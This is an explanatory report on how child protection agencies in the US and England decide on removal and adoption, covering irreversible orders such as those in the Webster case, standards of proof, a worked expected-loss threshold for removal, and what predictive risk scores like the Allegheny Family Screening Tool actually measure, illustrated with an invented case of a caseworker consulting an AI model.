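# How an AI assistant should advise caseworkers on family decisions that cannot be undone

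## How child protection decisions are made and where AI is used

Child protection is the branch of public social services that deals with children who may be suffering abuse or neglect at home. State and county agencies do this work in the United States, partly with federal money, and local councils do it in England. Caseworkers (called social workers in England) assess reports about children and recommend or take action. Their choices range from closing a case after one phone call to asking a court to end the legal tie between parent and child.

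Most children reported to child protection agencies stay at home. For some, the agency seeks removal from the parents' home into foster or other care. For a smaller number, a court later makes a permanent order, such as adoption or the termination of parental rights. Agencies have long given their staff formal aids for these decisions, first paper checklists and then statistical models. More recently, staff have begun using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly to write up notes. Caseworkers can just as easily ask these systems about the decisions themselves, such as whether a baby should go home.

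### From referral to permanent order

In both countries the sequence starts with a referral, a report to the authorities that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. Most US referrals come from people required by state law to report, according to *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), a factsheet from the Children's Bureau, the federal child welfare office. An agency worker then decides whether to investigate the referral (screen it in) or not (screen it out). Workers screen out referrals that contain too little information to follow up or that fall outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. They have little to go on beyond the caller's account and any records the agency already holds on the family. In the 2024 fiscal year, US agencies screened in 47.1 percent of 4.365 million referrals, and their investigations identified 532,228 children as victims, according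 to the federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

Under the government's guidance *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, an English council has one working day to decide how to respond to a referral and up to 45 working days to complete an assessment. The Children Act 1989 requires the council to make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. These enquiries usually begin with a discussion between social workers, police and health staff. If the enquiries confirm the concern, a conference of professionals and family members meets within 15 working days of that discussion and decides whether the child needs a protection plan.

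US caseworkers respond to a screened-in report within a few hours to a few days, depending on the alleged harm and on state law. They may talk to the parents, the child, doctors, teachers and child-care providers. They usually end with one of two findings. "Substantiated" means that the caseworker believes abuse or neglect, as the state defines it, took place. "Unsubstantiated" means either that the evidence was insufficient or that the events did not meet the legal definition. An old unsubstantiated referral in a file therefore does not rule out abuse or neglect, but it is not evidence of it either.

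A child in immediate danger can be removed from home before the investigation is finished. Police in every US state may do this without a court order, according to a briefing paper for the Montana Legislature (2016). Montana gives the same power to county attorneys and child protection workers if they believe the child is in "immediate or apparent danger of harm". A court reviews the removal afterwards. Minnesota Statutes' *Emergency Removal Hearing* requires a hearing within 72 hours, excluding weekends and holidays, and most states set a limit of one to three working days, according to the *Preliminary Protective Hearing Benchcard*, a courtroom guide. At that first hearing, the judge mainly decides whether there is probable cause to remove the child or keep the child in shelter care during the investigation, and whether reasonable efforts by the agency could avoid removal. Probable cause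 is a low standard of proof, and the evidence is largely what a caseworker could collect in a few days.

Social workers in England cannot remove a child on their own authority. The police can keep a child in protection for up to 72 hours. Otherwise the council needs the parents' agreement or a court order. An emergency protection order lasts up to eight days and can be extended once by up to seven. The court normally makes one because it has reasonable cause to believe that the child is likely to suffer significant harm without it. To keep the child away from home for longer, the council starts care proceedings and can ask for an interim care order while they run.

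At the later adjudicatory hearing in the US, the court takes evidence and decides whether maltreatment occurred. It can then order services for the parents, set visits, and place the child with relatives or in foster care. Federal law requires a permanency hearing within 12 months of the child's entry into care and every 12 months after that. For most children, the plan is to return home. The Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997 also directs states to start proceedings to terminate parental rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care. The National Council For Adoption's *Children Are Languishing in Foster Care* criticizes states for often missing this deadline. In England, care proceedings have a statutory limit of 26 weeks, though many run longer. The child has an independent guardian in the case, and medical experts often give evidence. The court may send the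 child home, place the child with a relative, make a care order, or make a placement order, which allows the council to place the child for adoption, if necessary without the parents' consent.

The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) reported 176,730 exits from US foster care in fiscal 2024. Of these, 45 percent were returns to parents or caregivers and 27 percent were adoptions. NCSACW, a centre on substance use and child welfare, estimates that 31,919 of the 173,497 children who entered care in fiscal 2025 were under one year old, about three times as many as at any other single age.

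More facts become available as a case moves through the courts, but emergency removal, the fastest decision, is made with little information. In an ACF statement (2026), Alex Adams, who heads the agency, described caseworkers as deciding "often under significant pressure and without complete information".

### Checklists, risk models and assistants

US agencies began adopting formal risk assessment in the 1990s, according to StateScoop, a news site on technology in state government. The older aids are checklists, and one widely used set is Structured Decision Making (SDM), from the non-profit Evident Change. For the hotline stage, Evident Change's *SDM Screening and Response Instructions Manual* (2025), written for North Carolina, defines each item so that two workers who take the same call should tick the same boxes. A separate SDM form scores risk. The worker answers fixed questions about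 such things as earlier referrals and the children's ages, adds up the points and reads off a risk level, which the worker and supervisor can override. Anyone with the form can see which answers produced the total.

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate the likelihood of a later event, such as removal. It draws on data already in the agency's case management system, so nobody fills in a form. The worker sees a risk score, often from 1 to 20. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which hotline staff use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) describes manual checklists as slow, open to human error and of "minimal predictive accuracy", and automated models as more accurate and more consistent. The brief urges states to adopt these models, so its comparison may favor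 them.

Language-model assistants produce text: transcripts, summaries of files, draft letters, answers to questions and comments on planned decisions. Magic Notes, a commercial product that several English councils use, records a social worker's meeting through a phone, analyses it and generates an assessment of the person in question. It can also recommend follow-up actions, according to the literature review *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025). The social worker and line manager then have to check the result.

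An agency can check a risk model, which predicts one defined event, by counting how often that event follows a high score. It can check a points total in much the same way. An AI assistant's written advice has no fixed scale, often predicts no single event, and can change with the wording of the question, so the agency must decide what a good answer would have been before it can score the advice against outcomes.

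### What agencies use and what they plan

Note-taking is the best-documented use of AI in social work in England. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* brings together research that Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned in spring 2025. Of 155 social workers surveyed, 40 percent had used AI with direction from their employer, and 24 percent had used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) without such direction. The most common tools were virtual assistants, transcription software, help with case records, and chatbots. Some employers banned AI from face-to-face meetings, while others encouraged it on home visits. Some social workers had put personal information into public chatbots.

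The sample is small and covers social work generally, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. In *Transcribing trust*, Parker (2025) similarly estimates that about a third of social workers use generative AI tools that can transcribe, based on a poll by the magazine *Community Care*. Parker is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on technology and society. Both figures date from 2025, and uptake has probably risen since.

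Note-taking tools and advice tools already overlap. Parker points out that "transcription" may be the wrong name for products that also summarise, write reports or support decisions. Donald Forrester, a professor of social work at Cardiff University, said in the CELCIS webinar *What could AI mean for children's social care?* that some administrative tools also suggest what should happen next. An error in a summary can therefore affect a decision even when nobody asked the tool for advice. The 24 percent who use generative AI without direction may ask it anything. If caseworkers are already getting AI advice on removal, it is most plausibly in this group, out of the employer's sight, though the survey did not measure it.

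Social workers expect AI to help more with administrative work than with decisions. In the same survey, 83 percent of respondents saw potential to cut administrative work, while 48 percent were positive about its capacity to aid decisions and 46 percent about its capacity to identify risk and need. Haider and colleagues concluded that AI is "not yet reliable in predicting risk and making decisions" in children's and adults' services. Their evidence was indirect, because 95 percent of the peer-reviewed articles they examined came from health disciplines. Their review also dates from September 2025, so it cannot cover the much stronger models on sale at the end of 2026. Social workers who advised the review team said that a tool that listens to a meeting misses body language and what people leave unsaid, a problem that better models may not remove.

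The US federal government is promoting predictive models in child welfare. On 13 November 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Secretary of Health and Human Services to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI tools to recruit and keep foster carers, match children with carers, and direct federal money to where it does the most good. These purposes do not include screening or removal. A March 2026 brief from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) adds hotline screening, supervision of open investigations and monitoring of children who remain at home. The brief says that uses "include or could include" those it lists, so readers can't tell which are already in place.

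In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) announced a $6 million programme to test predictive analytics in child welfare. In August it chose ten jurisdictions, each to receive roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot starting on 30 September. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on placements, permanency or paperwork. Adams told StateScoop that the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". Only a handful of US agencies had adopted predictive risk models by then. Nebraska plans to build its own platform, without an outside vendor, to help staff prioritise cases, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*.

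Indiana's pilot shows how unsettled these plans are. In Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), the agency promised predictive risk models, staff training and an evaluation, but did not mention matching children to foster homes. By 1 December, Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) described a matching tool that would look for patterns in past successful placements and try to repeat them. The agency's chief of staff, Harmony Gist, said that AI would likely play some part, that confidentiality rules currently limit its use, and that staff would review the matches and could override them. The need for placements is real, and in 2025, 228 children in Indiana stayed in an agency office for more than 23 hours. But the algorithm does not exist yet, and it would help choose a foster home only after the decision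 to remove a child.

As of the end of 2026, note-taking assistants are in everyday use in England and risk scores are in use at a few US agencies. Placement matching in Indiana and most of the other federal pilots are funded but still at the planning stage. Forrester's centre in Cardiff is developing an app that listens to social workers' conversations with families and gives feedback on their skills. No purpose-built assistant that advises on removal appears in ACF's list of uses or among the common tools in the English survey.

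### An invented case

The following case is fictional. A ten-month-old baby is in hospital with a broken thigh bone, and the parents cannot explain how it happened. The agency's file contains two neglect referrals about the household, both several years old. The predictive risk model scores the family 18 out of 20. The file contains no test results for bone diseases such as osteogenesis imperfecta, an inherited condition in which bones break easily, and no note that a doctor considered testing for one. Tomorrow the caseworker must advise her manager whether to seek the baby's removal.

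The risk score fits an American setting better than an English one. In a state like Montana, the caseworker may have the legal power to take the baby herself, but she would have to satisfy a judge within days. In England, she would advise on whether the council should apply to the court, which could hold a hearing almost immediately.

On a points-based form, the baby's age and the old referrals would raise the total. The risk model has used the agency's records to produce a score of 18. Neither this agency's form nor its model has a field for whether a bone test was ordered, so the missing test affects neither number. The caseworker also has an AI assistant that can read the hospital letter, the referrals, the score and her own notes together. This evening she asks it whether she should recommend removal.

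## What makes a family decision irreversible

The caseworker in the invented case must advise on removal, which, unlike adoption, is temporary on paper. An assistant that treated only adoption as irreversible would miss most of the permanent mistakes the caseworker could make tomorrow.

A decision about a family can be irreversible in three senses. It can be legally final, as a permanent order is. It can be legally reversible but have effects that cannot be undone, as when a baby stays so long with foster carers that going home means losing the only parents the child remembers. It can also be a decision not to act that results in irreversible harm, as when an agency leaves a child at home and a parent kills or permanently injures the child.

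### Orders that a court cannot undo

English courts can undo most of the orders they make for children who cannot live with their parents. A care order puts a child in the council's care, and parents can ask the court to discharge it. A special guardianship order lets a relative or another carer make the decisions a parent would, and parents who show a significant change of circumstances can ask the court to end it. Parents can apply to revoke a placement order, but only until the council places the child with prospective adopters. But once a court makes an adoption order, the law treats the child as if born to the adopters.

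The Webster case tested how firmly the courts hold to this. In November 2003 a hospital admitted Mark and Nicky Webster's second child, known as B in the judgments, and found several fractures. B had a feeding disorder and had consumed nothing but soya milk for at least a year. Doctors said the fractures could only have been caused intentionally, according to the BMJ's *Discovery of new cause for fractures among children who were adopted*. In May 2004 a judge agreed that one or both parents had caused them. He made care orders for all three of the couple's children and freed them for adoption without the parents' consent. The children were adopted in December 2005.

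The Websters had a fourth child in 2006, and Norfolk's council began care proceedings over him too. In 2007, new expert evidence suggested that B's fractures came from scurvy, iron deficiency or both, brought on by the soya milk. The proceedings over the fourth child stopped and he stayed with his parents. The Websters asked the Court of Appeal for permission to challenge the three adoptions.

In February 2009, the Court of Appeal refused to set aside the adoptions of the Websters' children. Lord Justice Wall held that the adoptions had to stand even if the parents had suffered a serious injustice, as the New Law Journal's *Adoption Appeal* (2009) reports. He added that with reasonable diligence the parents could have obtained the medical evidence in time for the 2004 hearing. The court also thought that reversing the adoptions after three years was too late and would not be in the children's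 interests. The Judicial Communications Office's *Summary of the Court of Appeal (Civil Division) Judgment* (2009) acknowledges that the Websters "may be right" to believe they suffered a miscarriage of justice.

The judges did not fault the doctors. B's injuries strongly suggested abuse, and abuse is far more common than scurvy, so anyone reasoning only from frequencies would have reached the same conclusion. But very few children live on soya milk, and B's diet was as unusual in 2003 as in 2007. The one lesson the Judicial Communications Office drew was to get second opinions on children's injuries as early as possible, especially when the facts are unusual. In the invented case, the caseworker still has time to ask about the missing bone test.

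For some years after Webster, several High Court judges believed they could revoke a valid adoption order in exceptional circumstances. A case about two girls, X and Y, settled the question. The council placed them with an adoptive mother in 2012, when they were five and four, and the adoption order followed in 2013. In 2021 both girls moved in with their birth mother, and X later moved to her birth father's home. The adoptive mother applied to have the adoptions revoked, and both girls and their birth mother supported her. The High Court judge found that revocation would be in Y's best interests, but held that she had no power to order it on welfare grounds alone.

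In 2025 the Court of Appeal went further and ruled that no court hearing a case for the first time can set aside a valid adoption order. Judges could not supply a remedy that Parliament had chosen not to provide just because an adoption had "turned out badly". The Court of Appeal left room for very rare exceptions, but the Supreme Court unanimously removed these on 22 April 2026 (summarised in UK Supreme Court, *In the matter of X and Y (Children)*, 2026). In the full judgment, *X and Y (Children)*, Stephens and Simler (2026) wrote that they could not imagine a situation in which human rights law would require a court to revoke a valid adoption.

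There are still a few ways to undo an adoption order. A party can appeal, sometimes years late, if the order rests on a legal error. In one case a judge allowed an appeal three years after a step-parent adoption because someone had obtained the order by deception. A second adoption can replace the first, but only if the application is made before the child turns 18, and X and Y were adults by the time of the ruling. There is also an exception when one birth parent adopted the child alone and the birth parents later marry, though nobody could point the court to a case that had used it.

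The judges gave practical reasons for this strictness. If adoptions could be undone, adopters might commit themselves less fully and fewer people might come forward. The Association of Lawyers for Children told the court that 3 to 5 percent of adoptions break down. Parliament has in effect accepted a bad legal outcome for some of those children to give other adopted children a secure family.

The nearest US equivalent is the termination of parental rights. In 1982, New York law allowed courts to set aside such orders on narrow grounds, such as new evidence or fraud, but the state's side conceded that nobody had ever used this provision to undo a finding of permanent neglect. Some states have since passed laws that let courts reinstate parental rights, mostly for older children who have not been adopted.

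### Losses that no order can reverse

Foster care can become irreversible without any permanent order. In 1974 officials in Ulster County, New York, placed Jed Santosky in a foster home when he was three days old. A judge did not terminate his parents' rights until April 1979, when Jed was four. In the years between, the county planned to return him and his two older siblings to their parents, but Jed had not lived with them since his first days.

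If the ten-month-old in the invented case enters care tomorrow and English proceedings take the full 26 weeks, the child will have spent more than a third of its life away from its parents by the end. In the US, where the first permanency hearing can come 12 months after entry into care, the share would be more than half. The emergency decision can also strongly influence the permanent one, because a judge who must consider the child's welfare will hesitate to move a settled toddler, even if the original reason for removal now looks weak.

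Leaving a child at home can be just as final, because if the child dies there, no later order can correct the decision. Peter Connelly, a 17-month-old in north London, died in August 2007 after months of injuries at home. During those months he was on a child protection plan and professionals saw him repeatedly.

So neither removal nor doing nothing is a safe default while the facts are unclear. A child's death at home usually leads to an inquiry and often a press campaign, but when an agency removes a baby who would have been safe, the mistake often goes undiscovered because nobody observes the life the child would have had with its parents. The Websters' case was unusual because new medical evidence turned up. An agency that learns only from its known mistakes will therefore learn far more about children it wrongly left at home than about children it wrongly removed.

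### How sure a court must be

US law guards against wrong permanent orders mainly through the standard of proof. New York used to terminate parental rights on a "fair preponderance of the evidence", which means that the facts alleged are more likely true than not. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution requires at least "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Thirty-five states already required a higher standard than New York did.

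Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, considered how much parents stood to lose and the permanence of that loss. He reasoned that wrongly ending parents' rights destroys a family unnecessarily, while wrongly refusing to end them leaves the child in "an uneasy status quo". He considered the first mistake more serious, so he thought a standard that divides the risk of error almost equally between the two was inappropriate.

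That comparison holds for termination but not for removal. When a New York court heard a termination case, the child had already been in care for over a year, and if the case failed, the judge could keep the child in care. At the point of removal, the child is still with the parents or about to go back to them, and wrongly refusing removal can leave a baby in danger. So it is consistent to let an agency remove a child on probable cause but require clear and convincing evidence before a court ends the parents' rights.

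Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, accepted the method but weighed the mistakes differently. A child whose parents wrongly keep their rights may go back to an abusive home or spend years moving between foster homes. He cited a finding that over half the children in New York's "temporary" foster care had been there for more than two years. If the two mistakes are about equally bad, he argued, a state may choose a standard that treats them equally. He relied on an earlier opinion by Justice Harlan, who wrote that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two kinds of error.

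### The decision threshold

We can write Harlan's principle as a formula. The decision threshold is the probability of harm above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. Let *p* be the probability that the baby in the invented case will suffer serious harm at home. Let *L* be the loss from leaving a child who is then harmed, and *R* the loss from removing a child who would have been safe. For simplicity, we assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

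Leaving the baby at home then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and removing the baby has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Removal is the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*. Rearranged, this gives:

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

The threshold for removal is the loss from a wrongful removal divided by the sum of the losses from both errors. Suppose that leaving a child who is then harmed is a loss of 100, and removing a child who would have been safe is a loss of 60. The threshold is then 60 / 160, or 0.375. If the probability of harm is 0.30, the expected loss is 30 for leaving the baby at home and 42 for removal, so a caseworker who had to choose tonight would leave the baby at home. All these figures are invented, and the 0.30 is not derived from the family's risk score of 18.

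When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the preponderance standard that Rehnquist defended. The US Supreme Court put no number on "clear and convincing". If it meant 75 percent, a figure used here purely for illustration, a wrongful termination would be three times as bad as a wrongful refusal to terminate. The match is loose because a standard of proof usually applies to past events, while the threshold applies to a prediction.

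Even a justified removal costs the child something. If it costs 20 instead of nothing, the threshold rises from 0.375 to about 0.43.

### What waiting is worth

The caseworker's third option is to wait for a test and protect the baby in the meantime with a safety plan, an agreement about who looks after the child and under what supervision. The baby might stay on the ward for a few more days, or a relative might move in. Suppose the plan's harm counts as 2, including any extra risk and distress. Suppose also that the test is right nine times in ten, both for babies who would be harmed at home and for babies who would be safe there. The agency removes the baby if the test predicts harm and leaves the baby at home if it predicts safety.

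| Option | Cost if the baby would be harmed at home (probability 0.30) | Cost if the baby would be safe (probability 0.70) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at home now | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Remove now | 0 | 60 | 42 |
| Wait for the test | 2 + (0.1 × 100) = 12 | 2 + (0.1 × 60) = 8 | 9.2 |

Waiting for the test result cuts the expected loss from 30 to 9.2 because the result might change the decision. A bad result would raise the probability of harm from 0.30 to about 0.79, well above the threshold of 0.375, and a good one would lower it to about 0.05. A test that could not move the probability across the threshold would not improve this decision, even if it measured something else accurately.

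Economists worked out in 1974 why a planner who ignores the prospect of learning more will make irreversible choices too often. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area whose value is uncertain but will be better known later. Development cannot be undone, while preservation leaves both choices open, so a planner who expects to learn more should develop only if the expected benefits exceed those of preservation by some margin. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

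In the economists' problem, only one option destroys something for good, so doing nothing keeps options open. But the baby can suffer an irreversible loss either way. The safety plan is like preserving the forest, provided it keeps the baby safe, but leaving the child at home without protection is not. An assistant that cited the value of waiting as a reason to send the baby home tonight would be misreading the argument.

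### Where the calculation can mislead

Delay can also harm an infant. English adoption law tells courts to bear in mind that delay is, in general, likely to harm the child's welfare. Suppose each week of the safety plan does 2 units of harm. Waiting is then better than deciding tonight only if the result arrives within about 11 weeks. On these numbers, a few days for a blood test and a second opinion are easy to justify, but half a year of uncertainty is not. The plan must also keep the baby safe, because each percentage point of risk that the baby suffers serious harm during the wait adds about 1 unit to the expected harm of waiting.

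The example also assumes a better test than any real one. A bone test cannot show whether the parents are dangerous, because children with brittle bones can also be abused, and a normal result would leave an accident as a possible explanation. But waiting can be better than deciding now even with a much less accurate test. If the plan subtracts 2 from the value of waiting, the result only has to be right more than about 61 times in 100.

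The numbers assigned to the harms are harder to defend. Many people would refuse to put a child's death and a family's separation on one scale, and those who agreed would choose different numbers. If a wrongful removal is scored at 40 instead of 60, the threshold falls to 0.29, and the same probability of 0.30 now favours removal tonight. Waiting is much less sensitive to the disputed figure, since its expected harm is 7.8 with the lower number and 9.2 with the higher one. Two people who disagree about whether to remove the baby can therefore still agree to get the test first, which makes the waiting calculation more useful to the caseworker than the threshold.

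### What removal does to children in borderline cases

Comparing children in foster care with children at home would give a misleading estimate of the harm removal does, because agencies remove the children in the worst situations. Three US studies avoid this problem by using the way agencies assign investigators. Where each new case goes to the next investigator in line, similar families can get a strict or a lenient one more or less by chance, so economists can compare the children's later lives. The results apply only to borderline cases, in which the choice of investigator decides whether a child is removed.

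Joseph Doyle used this method on Illinois data in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007) to study juvenile delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment. He found that children in borderline cases, especially older children, tended to do better when they stayed at home. The estimated effects were very large, and he urged caution about their size.

Max Gross and E. Jason Baron found the reverse in Michigan, where foster care made children in borderline cases safer and improved their results at school (*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, 2022). The gains appeared after the children had left care, when most were back with their birth parents. Gross and Baron think the parents' own progress in the meantime was an important reason. If so, the benefit came from a temporary removal that ended in a return home, and is little evidence for permanent orders.

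In *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes* (2022), Anthony Bald and colleagues found higher test scores among Rhode Island girls removed when young, and no detectable effect on the scores of boys or older girls. For older children, they found few significant effects on convictions, finishing high school or teenage births. Effects too small or too uncertain to detect may still exist.

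The Illinois and Michigan findings conflict, and nobody knows for certain why. The studies cover different states and years, measure different outcomes and include children of different ages. The alternative to foster care also varies, since a family that keeps its child may get a lot of help or none. Together, the three studies rule out any general claim that removal harms or helps borderline children.

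The studies cannot establish the figure of 60 either, because they estimate an average effect over all borderline children, some of whom were in danger at home, whereas the formula requires the harm to a child who would have been safe there. School results and convictions also leave out what the child and the parents lose while they are apart. An assistant that told the caseworker "research shows foster care is harmful" would be giving her only one side of a disagreement, based on children mostly unlike a ten-month-old with a broken thigh bone.

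### The law sets the standard

The law sets the threshold for these decisions, so neither the caseworker nor the assistant can choose it. In England a court can make a care order only if the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm that is attributable to the parents' care or to the child being beyond parental control. The court cannot make the order just because a better home is available elsewhere. In 2026 the Court of Appeal applied the same idea to special guardianship at the end of care proceedings. According to *Special guardianship orders and threshold of harm* (Parijaat, 2026), a court should typically ask whether the family has crossed the legal threshold of harm, as well as what would be best for the child. Before an adoption, English courts must also be satisfied that no lesser order will do.

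Legal standards also differ between US cases. For children covered by the Indian Child Welfare Act, a federal law on Native American families, a court can end parental rights only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Two families with the same probability of harm can therefore face different legal tests, and an assistant that applied 0.375 to both would be wrong about at least one.

If the missing bone test in the invented case showed brittle bones, the formula would give a lower probability of future harm. The diagnosis could matter more in an English court because of the legal wording. A fracture caused by disease is not attributable to the parents' care, so the council would need other evidence to get an order.

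## What a child protection risk score measures

The decision threshold applies to the probability that the baby in the invented case will suffer serious harm at home. The risk score of 18 out of 20 in the file probably doesn't estimate this, because scores of this kind usually estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home. The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

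### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. In August 2016 its Department of Human Services gave hotline staff the tool to help them decide which referrals to investigate. Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist at Auckland University of Technology, led the team that built it. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a US professor of social work.

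Hotline staff use the score only when they can choose whether to investigate. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a referral alleges abuse or severe neglect. The remaining referrals, which mostly allege neglect, made up 85 percent of the sample in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

For each of these referrals, the screener searches a county data warehouse for the names of everyone involved. The warehouse links records from many public services, including child protection, mental health, drug and alcohol, and homelessness services, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The model also uses court, jail and birth records. It uses information about the alleged victim,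 the other children, the parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. It does not use race as a predictor.

For each child in the home, the model estimates the probability that a court will order that child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, choosing from about 800 variables, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

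The tool then converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. The developers ranked the predictions in their test data and divided them into 20 equal groups. A child who scores 20 has a predicted probability that would have been in the top 5 percent of those predictions. The score is therefore a rank among children referred from 2010 to 2014, and a one-point increase can mean a small or large rise in probability.

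The screener sees one result for the whole referral, based on the highest-scoring child. *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the tool using county data, gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The referral may concern only the five-year-old, but the screener sees a high-risk family. By design, scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of the children in the test data. However, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that 29.3 percent of the children in discretionary referrals came under the rule for top scores in the tool's first two years. One likely reason is that siblings share the highest score in the family.

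Under the current rule for top scores, if the score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. The software sets the decision to "investigate", and only a supervisor can change it. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software shows a low-risk label and recommends screening out. Staff can overrule this recommendation without a supervisor. In all other cases, the screener sees the number but no recommendation.

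Allegheny County does not show the score to anyone who works on a case after the screening decision, including investigators and caseworkers. The caseworker in the invented case would therefore not see the 18. A referral alleging that someone broke a baby's leg would go straight to investigation. An agency that put the 18 in the case file would be using a screening score for a decision about removal, which the Allegheny tool was not designed to inform.

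### Changes between versions

The first version, in use until November 2018, contained two models. One predicted removal within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted a new referral within two years if it did not. The screener saw the higher of the two results. A family could therefore score 17 because someone was likely to report it again, even if removal was unlikely.

The second version replaced it in December 2018 and predicted only removal. The county dropped the other model because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The developers also removed data on welfare payments and food stamps and added birth records. The low-risk rule dates from the same period, and the county widened it in October 2019 to cover more families.

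Rittenhouse and her co-authors date a third version from July 2019 and call it the most recent. The ACLU describes the model in use in July 2021 as a revision of the second version, so the version numbers need checking before anyone compares results. In October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use.

Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties have introduced similar tools. Oregon stopped using its own screening algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about race.

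### Removal as a proxy for harm

The model predicts court-ordered removal, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal is the model's proxy target, a recorded event predicted in place of the outcome people care about.

A risk model has to predict a proxy for abuse because no agency has a complete record of which children were abused. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar model built from Danish records. That model predicts removal from the home because removal usually follows severe maltreatment and is common enough to predict. Child deaths are a clearer sign of harm, but only five children in Denmark died by homicide in 2019, far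 too few to train a model.

Removal is an official decision that requires someone to report the family, the agency to investigate, a caseworker to recommend removal and a judge to agree. If a parent abuses a child and nobody notices, the training data record no removal, just as they do for a child who was safe. If a court removes a child who would have been safe at home, the data record a removal, and the model learns to give similar children high scores.

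The screening decision also affects what the data can show. In the Allegheny records from 2010 to 2014, 13 percent of children in screened-in referrals entered care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those screened out. Screeners may have judged risk well, or the screened-out children may have stayed at home partly because nobody had investigated. The ACLU also describes a feedback loop in which the score influences which families the county investigates, some investigations lead to removals, and people later use those removals to judge or retrain the model.

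There is nonetheless good evidence that the scores contain some information about harm. In Denmark, children with the top two scores out of ten had about six times the odds of becoming victims of crime the following year as children with the bottom two. The pattern also appeared among children for whom the authorities had done nothing in the first four months, so removal cannot be the whole explanation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) compared scores from a sister tool in Colorado with hospital records that its developers had not used. Children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kind that maltreatment often causes. Rosholm and colleagues still say they cannot claim that their model predicts maltreatment, and the same caution applies to the tools in Pennsylvania and Colorado.

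A prediction that a case will end in removal is a good enough proxy for deciding which hotline calls need a closer look, but it can be a bad guide to whether a child should be removed. If the caseworker in the invented case treated a high predicted chance of removal as a reason to remove the baby, she would be relying on what courts and caseworkers did with similar families years ago. If they removed too many children, she would repeat their mistake, and the new removal would make the model look accurate.

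### What the score leaves out

The Colorado model uses allegations from past referrals but not the current allegation. Most of its predictive power comes from how much contact the people in the household have had with child protection before. Rittenhouse and her co-authors describe similar inputs for Allegheny, all from existing records, and do not mention the current allegation.

Grimon and Mills describe how the county trained its workers not to rely on the score alone. The training used examples to show that a child with no history may get a low score even when the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. It also showed that a child with a long history may score high when the new call describes nothing that meets the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

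If the 18 in the invented case comes from a model of this type, the score would be the same whether the baby had a broken thigh bone or a neighbor had complained about a dirty kitchen. The fracture, the parents' inability to explain it, and the missing bone test would not have affected the score.

The score probably does reflect the two old neglect referrals. A caseworker who reads them and then sees a score of 18 may think she has two separate reasons for concern, but the score largely summarises records like these. The referrals also predate the baby's birth, so they must be about somebody else in the household. If there is an older child, the 18 may be that child's score.

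The Danish model uses information about the current allegation, including who made the referral, the type of concern and whether the authorities classed it as severe. Models differ on this, so an assistant has to check the documentation for the model in question before assuming that its score ignores the allegation.

### From scores to probabilities

The Colorado tool displayed the predicted probability of removal in a corner of the screen, next to the score. Grimon and Mills give three of the values:

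| Score | Predicted probability of removal within two years | Expected number not removed, out of 100 such children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.5% | more than 99 |
| 15 | 14% | 86 |
| 20 | 48% | 52 |

Of the children who score 15 out of 20, 14 percent are removed from home within two years, though the score could easily be read as 75 percent. The removal rate rises by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15, then by another 34 between 15 and 20. Even at the top score, about half the children are not removed within two years. The ACLU notes that in Allegheny, too, fewer than half of the children with the highest score are removed.

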